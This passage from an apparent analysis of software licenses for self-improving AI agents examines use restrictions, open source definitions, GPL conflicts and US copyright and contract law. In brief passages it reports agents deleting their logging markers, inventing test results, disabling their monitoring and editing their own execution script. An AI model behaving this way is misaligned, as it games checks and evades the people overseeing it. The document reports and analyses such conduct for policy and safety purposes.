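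**Hyperparameter search.** Training a model requires settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model. Developers often have a program try many combinations and keep the best. If a simple script works through a list, no AI system is choosing the settings, so the clause doesn't apply. Some search programs use a statistical model to guess which settings to try next, and it is unclear from the clause whether such a program is an "AI System".

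If an agent runs the search, whether it is allowed depends on which model the agent is training. The AI Scientist's original templates train small models that could never replace the system, so tuning them is allowed. Tuning the agent's own successor is forbidden, even if the code and commands are identical. A lab could get around this by having the agent tune a small model and a person copy the best settings into the successor's training. The person would only have to read and approve a dozen numbers, even though those numbers might account for most of the improvement.

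A safety study that measures how often self-modifying agents disable their own monitoring has to run the agents' changes without approval, because a reviewer who rejected such changes would prevent the behavior being measured. The clause therefore forbids the study. It would also rule out Zhang and colleagues' side experiment on hallucinations, which produced the best evidence that these systems can cheat in this way.

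A general exemption for research would be useless, because nearly everyone who runs these experiments can call them research. The medical clause's requirement of independent and accountable oversight is more promising. Institutions can arrange such oversight. Sakana AI, for example, submitted its AI-written papers to a conference workshop with the full cooperation of the conference leadership and workshop organizers, though they cooperated on the peer review, not the safety of the code. A researcher working alone would have a much harder time finding an overseer, and the license would have to specify who qualifies as one.

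The clause forbids using the code for the purpose of self-modification, so it probably doesn't cover The AI Scientist's unintended changes to its own execution script, since the user's purpose was to produce a research paper. If the licensor instead forbade any use that results in self-modification, people could unknowingly break the license whenever a coding agent with access to its own files changed one.

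### Why the licensor can't define "unsafe" in advance

A clause that forbids only unsafe self-modification would be simpler, but how dangerous a run is depends mostly on choices people make after the licensor has published the code: which model they use, what the agent can access, how long it runs and whether anyone reads the logs. Zhang and colleagues recognize this in their README, where they consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use". That assessment no longer applies once somebody switches to a newer model.

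The text of a license stays the same in every copy that people have already downloaded, so specific limits would become outdated. A cap of 100 iterations might be reasonable for the models of 2025 but far too high for a later model that makes larger changes at each step. A limit on the underlying model's benchmark score would instead become too strict, eventually forbidding the use of any current model, even for harmless work.

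Listing dangerous behaviors doesn't work much better. Before the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a careful licensor might have thought of agents that delete files or attack other computers, but few would have foreseen the deleted logging markers, which the researchers discovered only by running the experiment. The list would always be a record of past failures, so it would be least useful for the first experiment of a new kind.

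The licensor could also leave "unsafe" undefined and let a court decide. The court would probably do so only after something had gone wrong, when it would be easy to call the run unsafe. If the license gave the decision to the licensor, users would depend on the opinion of a stranger who might change their mind. Cautious companies, the users most likely to obey the license, would probably choose other code.

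The medical clause partly solves this by referring to compulsory certification and to safety or quality standards that others maintain. A license for agent code could similarly require users to follow the current version of a published standard for sandboxing, logging and review. The standard's maintainers could update it as models improved, and the new rules would apply even to old copies of the code. But users would be agreeing to terms that someone else could change later, which companies' lawyers dislike. The licensor would also need a suitable standard, and none for self-modifying agents yet has the authority of medical certification.

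## Is code under such a license still open source?

Agent code under a use-restricted license is not open source by the Open Source Definition (OSD), the ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses to approve licenses. It is also not free software by the Free Software Foundation's definition. Supporters of RAIL accept this, and McDuff and colleagues call the conflict obvious. The label still matters because Linux distributions, software foundations and company lawyers use it to decide which code to accept, and a license can restrain only people who take the code.

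### What the definitions require

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) derived the Open Source Definition (OSD) from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution. Under criterion 5, a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Under criterion 6, it may not keep anyone from "making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that criterion 5 is meant to let the widest range of people contribute, and that criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop "license traps" that keep open source out of commerce.

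A clause against self-improvement experiments would exclude a kind of research, just as a clause against genetic research would. A licensor might argue that a ban on dangerous experiments falls outside the purpose of the criteria, since neither reason concerns harm, but the criteria are worded more broadly than those reasons.

The sample clause in the previous section is a closer case because it allows self-modification as long as a person approves each change. It restricts how the code is modified without limiting the field in which the code is used. It might still fail criterion 3, which requires a license to allow modifications, because an agent that edits its own code is modifying it.

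OSI reviewers would probably not spend long on the distinction. In April 2023 a software engineer asked the OSI to approve a "Restricted Artificial Intelligence License", which restricted the use of open source code by AI systems. It is unrelated to the Responsible AI Licenses, though they share an acronym. Carlo Piana, who sat on the OSI's board but was writing for himself as a licensing expert, replied in *Approval* (2023) that the document restricted "certain uses, users and fields of endeavour" and so conflicted with criteria 5 and 6. He added that legislation, unlike open source licensing, had some chance of improving how people handle AI.

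Even requiring users to obey the law can disqualify a license. According to the OSI's notes on criterion 5, a license may remind users of export controls but may not include those controls in its terms. By the same reasoning, the first item on BigScience's list, which forbids illegal uses, would be enough to exclude its license. Criterion 10 rules out licenses that require a click to accept, the method BigCode used for StarCoder, partly because code may run where nobody can see a pop-up window. Coding agents usually fetch and run code under the same conditions.

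The free software definition is stricter about conditions on how people run a program. Freedom 0 in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* is the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". "As you wish" covers the way a program is run as well as its purpose, so a license that requires users to run the code in a sandbox conflicts with freedom 0 even if they may use it for any purpose there.

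### Why the free software movement allows no exceptions

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), defended freedom 0 in a 2012 essay, *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He points out that freedom 0 exempts nobody from the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free program is still guilty of fraud, so a license term against fraud would be unnecessary. The disagreement is about uses that are legal or that governments tolerate, and most self-improvement experiments are legal.

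He argues that restrictions fail against the worst offenders, because a state that tortures people will ignore a license that forbids torture, and its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. This is a good argument about armies and secret services, but it is weaker for agent code, because many of the people who would run these experiments work at universities and companies that respond to legal letters.

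Stallman's argument about incompatible restrictions is harder to answer. People disagree about ethics, so each developer would forbid something different. He imagines some programs that nobody may use for processing pork, and others that people may use for processing any vegetable except spinach. Before each task, users would have to check the license of every component, including hundreds they never see. He expects most would give up and use proprietary software.

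Agent code would have the same problem even if every author had good intentions. One package's license might require a person to approve each change, another's might require a sandbox without internet access, and a third's might forbid self-editing. Someone who combined the three packages couldn't run a self-improvement experiment, however careful they were.

Stallman also considers restrictions wrong in themselves. He compares them to selling a pen with conditions on what the buyer may write. He says developers may choose which features to build but shouldn't control what people do with the result.

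The comparison with a pen doesn't fit agent code very well. A pen's owner chooses what it writes, but the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks and made edits that no person had chosen. His advice about features doesn't help much either, because an agent that can edit files is useful for ordinary programming, and anyone can add a loop that points it at its own files.

In April 2026 the FSF added RAIL to its list of nonfree licenses. Tux Machines' *Licensing / Legal* (2026) reprints the opening of the announcement. In it, the FSF calls the licenses unethical and says it still receives questions about them, although they have "not gained much popularity". The FSF was also concerned that their promoters market them as a solution to the ethical problems of machine learning.

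Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the further objection that users need the training data, settings, trained model and source code to control a machine-learning system, and RAIL doesn't require developers to release any of them. A company can therefore call a release responsible while keeping most of the system secret. This is a fair criticism of model licenses, but a less fair one of a license on agent code, where the developer has published the source.

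### The case for restricting use

Contractor and colleagues argue that AI differs from ordinary software because developers can't test it as thoroughly. A model's behavior depends on its training data, and nobody can be sure how it will respond to unfamiliar input. The developer may therefore know about a limit that users don't.

One of their examples is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, which performs very poorly elsewhere. Their sample clause forbids using it outside that region. Unlike Stallman's example about pork, this clause is based on a measured defect and doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. A developer could defend a sandboxing clause in the same way, by pointing out that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes invented test results.

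A warning would give users the same information without forbidding anything, and it would become irrelevant once somebody fixed the defect. If the weather model had a RAIL, whose restrictions extend to derivatives, a user who retrained it on European data still wouldn't be allowed to use it to forecast the weather in Europe. A clause is justified only if it stops people who would have ignored the warning.

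The ethical-source movement makes a moral argument instead. Its best-known advocate is the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke, who wrote the Hippocratic License. The OSD protects the people who use a program, but Ehmke and her allies are concerned about the people it is used against, who never receive a copy and have no rights under the license. In their view, a developer who allows every use has also made a moral choice and shares responsibility for the consequences.

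This argument fits self-improvement experiments fairly well, because an agent that escaped its operator's control could harm people who had never heard of it. Stallman doesn't deny that software can do harm, but he thinks laws should deal with it. The disagreement is partly about whether developers should have the power to restrict use, and partly about whether a license prevents enough harm to justify the incompatible terms.

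The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* mentions John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are not effective. It also suggests that the people behind RAIL think more about enforcing good behavior than about openness, but still recommends the paper by Contractor and colleagues.

Contractor and colleagues acknowledge research in which more permissive licenses attracted more contributions and may have led people to abandon competing projects with stricter terms. They also expect too many customized licenses to confuse users, which is close to Stallman's argument. They therefore propose a small set of standard clauses, similar to the Creative Commons licenses. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard for responsible AI licensing, which McDuff and colleagues hope will make the clauses more alike. Standard wording would reduce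 the confusion, but the licenses would still fail both definitions.

### What happened to earlier restrictions

Douglas Crockford's JSON license, with its "Good, not Evil" sentence, is the longest-running example of how distributors react to a use restriction. Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, treat it as nonfree and exclude code under it. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open source projects, allowed the license for years but barred it in 2016, and its projects then had to replace the affected libraries. The PHP developers replaced the language's JSON parser in version 7, partly because distributions wouldn't ship the old one.

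These projects objected that they couldn't promise good behavior on behalf of everyone downstream. Crockford has told audiences that IBM's lawyers asked him for an exception because they couldn't vouch for the company's customers, and that he gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use his code for evil.

Distributors can't assume that such a vague sentence has no legal effect. When the lawyer Kate Downing questioned in 2023 whether ethical restrictions are enforceable, Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, disputed that vagueness alone cancels a term. As long as lawyers disagree about this, a cautious distributor has to assume that the term applies.

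In August 2018 Jamie Kyle, a contributor to Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, added a clause to its MIT license. The clause denied permission to a list of organizations working with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. It directly violated criterion 5 because it named organizations. After strong criticism from other developers, the lead maintainer restored the plain MIT license within about a day and removed Kyle from the project.

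The clause would have had little effect even if it had stayed. Every earlier version of Lerna was available under the MIT license, so the listed companies could have kept using those versions or maintained a fork. The same is true of any agent code that a developer first releases under permissive terms and restricts later.

Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in September 2019, during a dispute over Chef, another ICE contractor. The developer Seth Vargo had deleted his public code, which Chef's software depended on, after learning that the company was selling to the agency. The first version was the MIT license with an added ban on uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The OSI said publicly that the license was not open source and asked Ehmke to remove wording that could suggest otherwise.

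Lawyers helped draft later versions, and version 3.0, from 2021, lets licensors choose additional restrictions from a list of modules. Ehmke avoided some of the vagueness of "Good, not Evil" by referring to an established document. But the Declaration was written for governments, and its articles are hard to turn into rules for software users. Few well-known projects have adopted the license.

A narrow safety clause might fare better than the clauses in these cases, because a company's lawyers can assess a duty to run an agent in a sandbox more easily than a duty to be good. They would still have to review it, which they don't have to do with the MIT license. Distributions such as Debian would reject the code with either kind of clause, because their rules exclude any restriction on use.

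### Why a clause can't be added to GPL code

A developer who builds an agent from other people's code may not have the right to restrict its use. Contractor and colleagues explain that this depends on that code's licenses. Apache 2.0 allows new terms on a modified version, but the GPL does not.

Under version 2 of the GPL, everyone who receives a copy of a program gets a license directly from the original author, and whoever passes the program on may not impose "any further restrictions" on the recipients' rights. The license also provides that "the act of running the Program is not restricted". A developer who copies a GPL file search routine into an agent, adds a clause against unsupervised self-modification to the whole program and publishes it has imposed a further restriction on the routine. The developer's rights under the GPL then end automatically, and publishing the agent infringes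 copyright.

Version 3, from 2007, also lets recipients delete the added term. The FSF explained this in a November 2023 statement about the Commons Clause, an added term that forbids selling the software. Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses* quotes the foundation as saying that it gave users this right to preserve the program's freedom. The database company Neo4j has still gone to court over the removal of a term it had added to its own code. The FSF also claims copyright and trademark rights in the GNU licenses, which it could use against people who publish altered versions.

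The GPL's rule applies to people who receive the code from someone else. A developer who wrote the whole program can choose any terms, because they don't need anyone else's permission. The rule also doesn't affect a company that adds internal rules and never distributes the program.

Running a GPL program is different from copying its code. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, and coding agents run it as a separate program. The GPL exempts the "mere aggregation" of separate works on the same disk, so an agent that only calls Git can have any license.

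Building on Apache-licensed code gives a developer more freedom but less control over users. A developer can take an Apache-licensed agent, improve its planning and release the new version with a safety clause. The clause doesn't cover the original agent, which remains available. Someone who wants to run an unsupervised experiment can start from the original and lose only the improved planning.

### A project that claims both licenses

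The ccBT project, mentioned earlier, offers its software under both version 2 of the GPL and a license made with the RAIL generator. On ccBitTorrent's *License* page, the project tells users that both "apply simultaneously". It lists the freedom to use the software for any purpose as a benefit of the GPL, and a few lines later lists the purposes that the RAIL forbids.

| What a user wants to do | GPL, version 2 | ccBT's RAIL |
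|---|---|---|
| Run the program | For any purpose | Except for 24 listed uses |
| Change it privately | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Publish a modified version | Allowed, under the GPL | Forbidden |
| Give a friend a copy | Allowed, with the source code | Forbidden |

A user who follows both sets of terms may run the program for purposes that aren't on the list of prohibited uses and make copies for internal use, and the GPL gives them no further permissions. Under section 7 of the GPL, people who can't satisfy contradictory obligations must stop distributing the program altogether. Even a volunteer who fixes a bug breaks the RAIL, because writing the fix creates a modified version.

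If the developers own all the code, they can offer it on such terms. A user could argue that the GPL notice had already granted permission to modify and share the code, and that a second document can't withdraw it. The user couldn't rely on the right to remove further restrictions, because that right comes from version 3 of the GPL and the project specifies version 2. If the program contains someone else's GPL code, the developers violate that author's license each time they publish the program on those terms.

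The developers may simply have wanted open source software that nobody could use for harm. Their page says the "A" in the license's name stands for "Artifact", but in the RAIL Initiative's scheme it stands for an application, which suggests that they didn't know the scheme well. Choosing the OpenRAIL type wouldn't have resolved the conflict over the 24 uses, because every RAIL restricts what people can use a program for.

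### Labeling instead of forbidding

A disclosure requirement is easier to reconcile with the OSD than a ban on certain uses. In March 2025, participants on the OSI's license review list discussed such a requirement in ModelGo, a set of licenses written for AI models. The clause requires anyone who distributes a model's output to indicate that it may contain AI-generated content.

Josh Berkus, a participant in the review, called this a "pretty novel notice requirement" and asked for the reason. The license's author replied that the clause didn't restrict any purpose, that it only required people to label generated content to reduce misinformation, and that it didn't require a watermark. The author compared it to the notice that DeepSeek displays when its chatbot gives legal advice.

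Berkus thought that, apart from the AI aspect, the clause resembled an advertising requirement. Some older licenses had one, including the original BSD license, which required advertisements to credit the University of California. But those terms credited the software's authors, whereas ModelGo's clause is meant to warn people who read the model's output. Berkus did not decide whether the clause fit the OSD, but he expected similar terms to become popular and wanted the list to settle the matter. Riehle (2025), in *Notice requirement for model output*, added that researchers already have to declare their use of AI when they submit articles, though they needn't always name the system.

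Open source licenses normally place no conditions on a program's output. The GPL covers output only if it contains part of the program. But ModelGo's clause applies to the output wherever it goes, as does the disclosure duty that Sakana AI reportedly attached to The AI Scientist-v2. If the OSI accepted ModelGo's clause, a license like Sakana AI's would have a stronger case for being open source, at least if it contained no other restrictions.

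A more modest duty that could suit agent code already exists in version 2 of the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified files to mark them with a notice of the change and its date. A developer who publishes a GPL-licensed agent that has rewritten its own code therefore has to label the rewritten files. A licensor could also require a note that an AI system made the changes, and the license would have a reasonable chance of still meeting the Open Source Definition (OSD). Like the GPL's other duties, this requirement would not apply to people who only run the agent privately.

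### Openness by degree

AI models make the question harder because developers often release only some of a model's parts. In 2024 the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition, partly in response to the spread of RAIL. McDuff and colleagues explain that it requires the weights, the code for training and testing, and the training data where the developer can share it. Models whose developers release unrestricted weights without the rest are "open weights", a category that includes most models under MIT or Apache 2.0.

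The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from 2024, sorts releases into three classes according to how many components the developer publishes under open licenses. In 2025 the foundation introduced OpenMDW, a single permissive license that covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation and doesn't restrict use.

These schemes measure how much of a system the developer has released, so they don't accommodate behavioral-use clauses, which limit what people may do with it. Agent code can be released in full, including every prompt, and still fail the OSD because of a single sentence in the license. A developer who wants credit for partial openness would do better to describe the terms accurately, as "source available with use restrictions", than to look for a grade that fits.

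### How widely developers use these licenses

Use-restricted licenses are common for models. McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024, which put RAIL second to Apache 2.0, with 38.1% of licensed repositories under Apache 2.0. By downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

The count is also weaker evidence of developers' preferences than it seems. Text-to-image models were the largest group because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so probably many of the people who uploaded such models didn't choose the license.

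Most of the 1,704,180 models in the 2025 analysis had no license, so only about 4.6% of all the models had a RAIL. RAIL's share of licensed models may have dropped even more since 2024 than it appears, because the earlier count listed 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 license separately, while the later paper does not distinguish RAIL from other licenses with behavioral-use clauses.

Both counts cover only models. The 2024 paper mentions "software and model repositories", but the numbers come from Hugging Face's model hub, and there is no comparable count for programs. The main evidence on code is the roughly 150 source code licenses from the online generator, a tiny number compared with the millions of public code repositories, and a few individual cases, such as the robotics platform GRID. This difference between models and code also explains how McDuff and colleagues could call adoption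 considerable while the FSF, which is mostly concerned with programs, saw little sign that the licenses were popular.

Some institutions encourage use restrictions. PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose licenses prohibit unethical use.

### Developers who moved to permissive terms

Several prominent developers have dropped use restrictions in later releases. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses in December 2024 and its R1 model under the MIT license a month later. Google's early Gemma models came with a prohibited-use policy, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. McDuff and colleagues report, however, that Stable Diffusion switched to an open source license and then back to a RAIL.

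They believe that model providers consider harmful uses but struggle with uncertainty about the clauses, which nobody has standardized or tested in court. The companies did not say this themselves. Competition is an equally plausible reason, because a company that wants other businesses to build on its model gains from a license that those businesses' lawyers already know.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under one of its ImpACT licenses, with use restrictions. It later moved the dataset to a permissive data license so that it could release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. An agent developer who adopts a restricted planning module or tool library would face the same obstacle to releasing the whole agent under open terms, and would probably look for an MIT-licensed alternative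 first.

Code remains open source when it is released under open source terms with added guidance on its use. Microsoft releases the weights of its Phi models this way, with guidance that asks users to obey the law and to think carefully before using the models in high-risk settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a similar approach, with warnings in its README file.

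## What legal claim would a licensor have against someone who broke the clause?

A licensor could sue for copyright infringement or for breach of contract. The two claims require different evidence and lead to different remedies, and most behavioral-use clauses suit one much better than the other. The best-known cases come from US courts, and European law differs on several points.

To win a copyright claim, the licensor has to own the copyright and show that the defendant did something the law reserves to the owner, mainly copying, modifying or distributing the code. The defendant will answer that the license allowed it. If the two sides disagree only about what the license covered, the licensor has to prove that the defendant went beyond it. *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, a commentary by the law firm Brooks Pierce, says that a copyright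 claim makes it easier to get an injunction, which is a court order to stop, and may let the licensor recover attorneys' fees and statutory damages, which require no proof of loss.

To win a contract claim, the licensor has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The usual remedy is enough money to cover the loss. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and courts order people to keep a promise only when money wouldn't be an adequate substitute.

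### Conditions and covenants

A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who copies code while breaking one is copying without permission. A covenant is a promise that comes with the permission. Breaking it leaves the permission in place, so the licensor has only a contract claim. Two appeals court decisions show how judges distinguish conditions from covenants.

Robert Jacobsen managed JMRI, a group of model-railroad enthusiasts who wrote a free program for the chips that control model trains and released it under the Artistic License, an open source license. Jacobsen accused Matthew Katzer and his company, which sold a competing program, of copying some of JMRI's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, which the license required. A district court in California thought the license was so broad that this was at most a breach of contract,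 and refused an injunction.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit overturned that decision, mainly because of the license's wording. The license's stated purpose was to set out the "conditions" for copying, and it allowed people to modify and distribute the code "provided that" they marked their changes. Under California contract law, "provided that" usually creates a condition. Katzer also argued that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect, since he gave the code away. The court disagreed, because free licensing can bring a programmer market share, a reputation and improvements from experts the programmer has never met. According to Amster Rothstein & Ebenstein's *Copying Of Open Source Software In Violation Of Artistic Licence*, Jacobsen would have had no copyright claim if the court had found the terms were merely covenants.

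The second case involved Blizzard Entertainment's online game World of Warcraft. A company called MDY sold about 120,000 licenses for Glider, a program that played the game's early levels while the player was away. Blizzard's terms of use prohibited bots. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright, because a computer copies the game into memory whenever the game runs, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered a $6.5 million judgment, which also covered Blizzard's other claims.

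In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit reversed the copyright ruling because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the license depend on obeying the ban. Delaware law, which governed the terms, treats ambiguous provisions as covenants where possible.

Better wording would not have saved Blizzard's claim, because the court also required the licensor's complaint to concern one of the rights reserved to copyright owners. It called this "a nexus between the condition and the licensor's exclusive rights" (quoted in Sookman, *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case*, 2010). Its example was a license to make one copy of a book on condition that the licensee not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only breach the contract. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract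 Covenants* (2011) explains that Glider didn't alter or copy the game. The judges worried that a software company could otherwise turn any behavior it disliked into infringement by forbidding it while the program was running.

Most behavioral-use clauses resemble the ban on bots. Someone who uses agent code to predict crimes copies the code into memory, as everyone who runs it does, but the licensor objects only to the predictions. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the licensor's claim would probably be for breach of contract, not copyright infringement, however the license words the restriction.

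A clause against unsupervised self-modification is more likely to count as a condition, because modifying a program is one of the rights reserved to its copyright owner. Mondaq's *World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe Video Game Developer's Copyright* gives the example of a limit on creating derivative works as a likely condition, and a ban on harassing other players as a covenant. The defendant would argue that the licensor is really objecting to the lack of a reviewer, and that review has nothing to do with copyright. But the Artistic License also attached a duty to the right to modify, and the Federal Circuit treated that duty as a condition.

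| Term in the license | What the breach involves | More promising claim |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the agent to predict crimes | Running the code | Contract |
| Run the agent only in a sandbox | Running the code | Contract |
| Don't modify the code unless a person approves each change | Modifying the code | Copyright, if the term is a condition |
| Include the license with every copy you distribute | Distributing the code | Copyright, if the term is a condition |

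The sample clause against unsupervised self-modification begins "You agree not to use", which is the language of a covenant. A licensor who wanted a copyright claim would instead permit modification "provided that" a person approves each change. This complicates drafting, because Mitchell recommended the word "agree" to make BigScience's restrictions clearer. BigCode's license includes both an agreement and a condition, which is probably the safest approach.

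The part of the sample clause about training a successor is harder to enforce through copyright. An agent might train a new model without copying any of its own code into it, so the licensor would again be objecting to something the agent did while running.

### Copies in memory and section 117

Running a program copies it into memory, so the person running it normally needs a license or an exception. Section 117 of the US Copyright Act provides an exception for someone who owns a copy of the program, as a reader owns a book, even if they don't own the copyright. The owner of the copy may make another copy or an adaptation if it is "an essential step in the utilization of the computer program".

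The exception doesn't help someone who only holds a license to their copy. The Ninth Circuit treats users as licensees if the copyright owner says it is granting a license, significantly restricts transfers of the software and imposes notable restrictions on use. Blizzard's license for World of Warcraft met all three conditions. For example, players could transfer the game only if they deleted their own copies and the recipient accepted Blizzard's terms.

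OpenRAIL licenses for agent code clearly meet the first and third parts, but the second is doubtful because users may give the code to anyone as long as they pass on the use restrictions. A user could argue that this doesn't significantly restrict transfer, so they own their copy. If a court accepted this, the user would not need the license to run the code, and the licensor could enforce restrictions on running it only as a contract. A plain RAIL, which bars redistribution, would leave less room for this argument, but it lacks the openness that makes an OpenRAIL attractive to other developers.

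Section 117 may allow some modifications. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let a company fix and extend programs that a consultant had written for it. Someone running a self-improvement experiment could argue that the agent's edits are similar adaptations. The comparison is weak because the company changed its software to keep using it in its business, and an agent that writes 80 versions of itself to find the best one does more than that. Section 117 also doesn't let people distribute an adapted program without the copyright owner's permission, so anyone who publishes an evolved agent still needs the license.

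### Whether the user agreed to anything

A contract requires agreement, but a user can clone a repository with a single command that shows no terms, and the license is just one of the downloaded files. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that courts usually enforce online terms that users have to click to accept. The Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website, and it treats a notice beside a sign-in button as an intermediate case.

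A license file in a repository is closer to terms that merely appear on a website. The Responsible AI Source Code License states that using the software counts as acceptance, but a user who never opened the file could say they never saw that statement. The licensor's best evidence would be something showing that the defendant knew about the license, such as a mention of it in their paper or a copy in their own repository.

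Denying the agreement is risky for a defendant, though, because without the license they may have had no permission to copy the code at all. Defeating the contract claim this way can therefore strengthen the copyright claim, unless section 117 or another exception applies.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Contract claims arise under state law, so a defendant can argue that a license term only recreates a right that federal law already governs. Most courts ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about which elements are enough.

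In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because copyright binds everyone and a contract binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow this decision, and a licensor would prefer to sue in one of them.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms of use restricted copying. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use of the text. The decision was an unpublished order, so other judges don't have to follow it.

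Copyright law can also preempt a contract that interferes with its purposes. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's attempt to use its terms of service to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. X didn't own the posts, and the judge thought it was creating a private copyright system that would apply to hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished these mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A public license also sets mass terms, but a developer who wrote the code has a much better claim to control it than X had to control its users' posts.

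The closer a clause is to copying and modification, the more likely it is to support a copyright claim, but the more likely a court is to preempt the contract claim. A ban on crime prediction is less likely to support a copyright claim, but a contract claim based on it is also less likely to be preempted. A clause against unsupervised self-modification falls somewhere in between, because it restricts modification but also requires a person to review the changes, which copyright law never does. A court might accept the review requirement as the extra element needed to avoid preemption.

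Preemption of the contract claim is much more serious for material that has no copyright than for human-written code, whose licensor can still sue for infringement. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts often preempt contract claims over uncopyrighted material too, because Congress meant to leave it free for anyone to use.

### The loss when the code is free

A licensor who proves a breach still has to show what it cost them. Someone who runs free code without supervision hasn't avoided a fee, and the licensor usually hasn't lost money. A court might award nominal damages, often one dollar, and could refuse to order anything else.

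Jacobsen faced this problem when his case returned to the district court. A brief on the JMRI website argues that losing the benefit of the defendants' promise to stay within the license was enough for a contract claim. In January 2009 the district court dismissed that claim as preempted. It also refused the injunction again because Jacobsen had not shown specific harm. He had earlier argued that courts could presume irreparable harm in copyright cases, but that presumption was already in doubt, and the Ninth Circuit later abandoned it.

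Jacobsen had a fairly strong case against a commercial competitor that admitted copying, but the parties settled only in 2010, about four years after he sued, and Katzer agreed to pay a modest $100,000. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the Federal Circuit then dismissed a further appeal by agreement without deciding the merits. The 2008 opinion remains the main support for enforcing free licenses through copyright.

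### Henderson and Lemley's case against AI terms of use

Henderson and Lemley conclude that the legal basis for most restrictions on AI models is very weak. Their argument starts with what the developer owns. A copyright license works because the user needs the licensor's permission, and if there is no copyright in the material, the user doesn't need it.

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model outputs, such as the text a chatbot writes. The Copyright Office requires a human author, and AI companies usually disclaim ownership of outputs anyway. They think model weights are probably unprotected too. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation. Henderson and Lemley don't think copyright in the training data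 would help, because developers rarely own the data and a model usually isn't similar enough to any particular work in it.

The developer would then have to rely on a contract, with the problems of agreement, preemption and loss. Other laws don't help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical controls that protect copyrighted works, but downloading a public model doesn't require bypassing any. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, punishes unauthorized access to a computer. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, a person with lawful access doesn't violate it merely by using what they obtained for a forbidden purpose.

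They expect terms that ban competing with the developer to be the least enforceable, and think narrow terms against harmful uses could survive, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. But they warn that such terms could discourage honest researchers without stopping people who intend harm, and could give policymakers a false sense of security. They would prefer legislation that restricts the harmful uses directly.

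Henderson and Lemley's argument about ownership mostly does not apply to agent code that a person wrote. They call the software around a model the part most likely to have copyright protection, but they think this protection matters little for models because the software that loads weights is simple and easy to replace. An agent's prompts, tools and work loop make up much more of its value, so copying them matters more.

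Copyright doesn't cover a program's method, so some parts of an agent may get very little protection. A file search tool, for example, may have only a few sensible designs. Two developers who follow the same published interface will also write similar code.

The arguments about contracts, the DMCA and the CFAA apply fully to agent code, since the user has lawfully downloaded a program and is running it on their own machine. The DMCA would matter more if the developer hosted part of the system behind access controls. Blizzard lost its copyright claim against MDY but kept a DMCA claim, because it had built software to detect bots and MDY had modified Glider to evade it.

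Henderson and Lemley's concern about honest research also applies, because the sample clause forbids some safety studies and the researchers most likely to obey it are the ones a licensor would least want to stop.

### Changes that no person wrote

Self-improving agents create an ownership problem that ordinary software doesn't have. A person may have written the first version, but a model writes the later changes, and US copyright law requires a human author.

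The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., affirmed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The courts didn't decide how much a person must contribute to become the author, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the image on its own.

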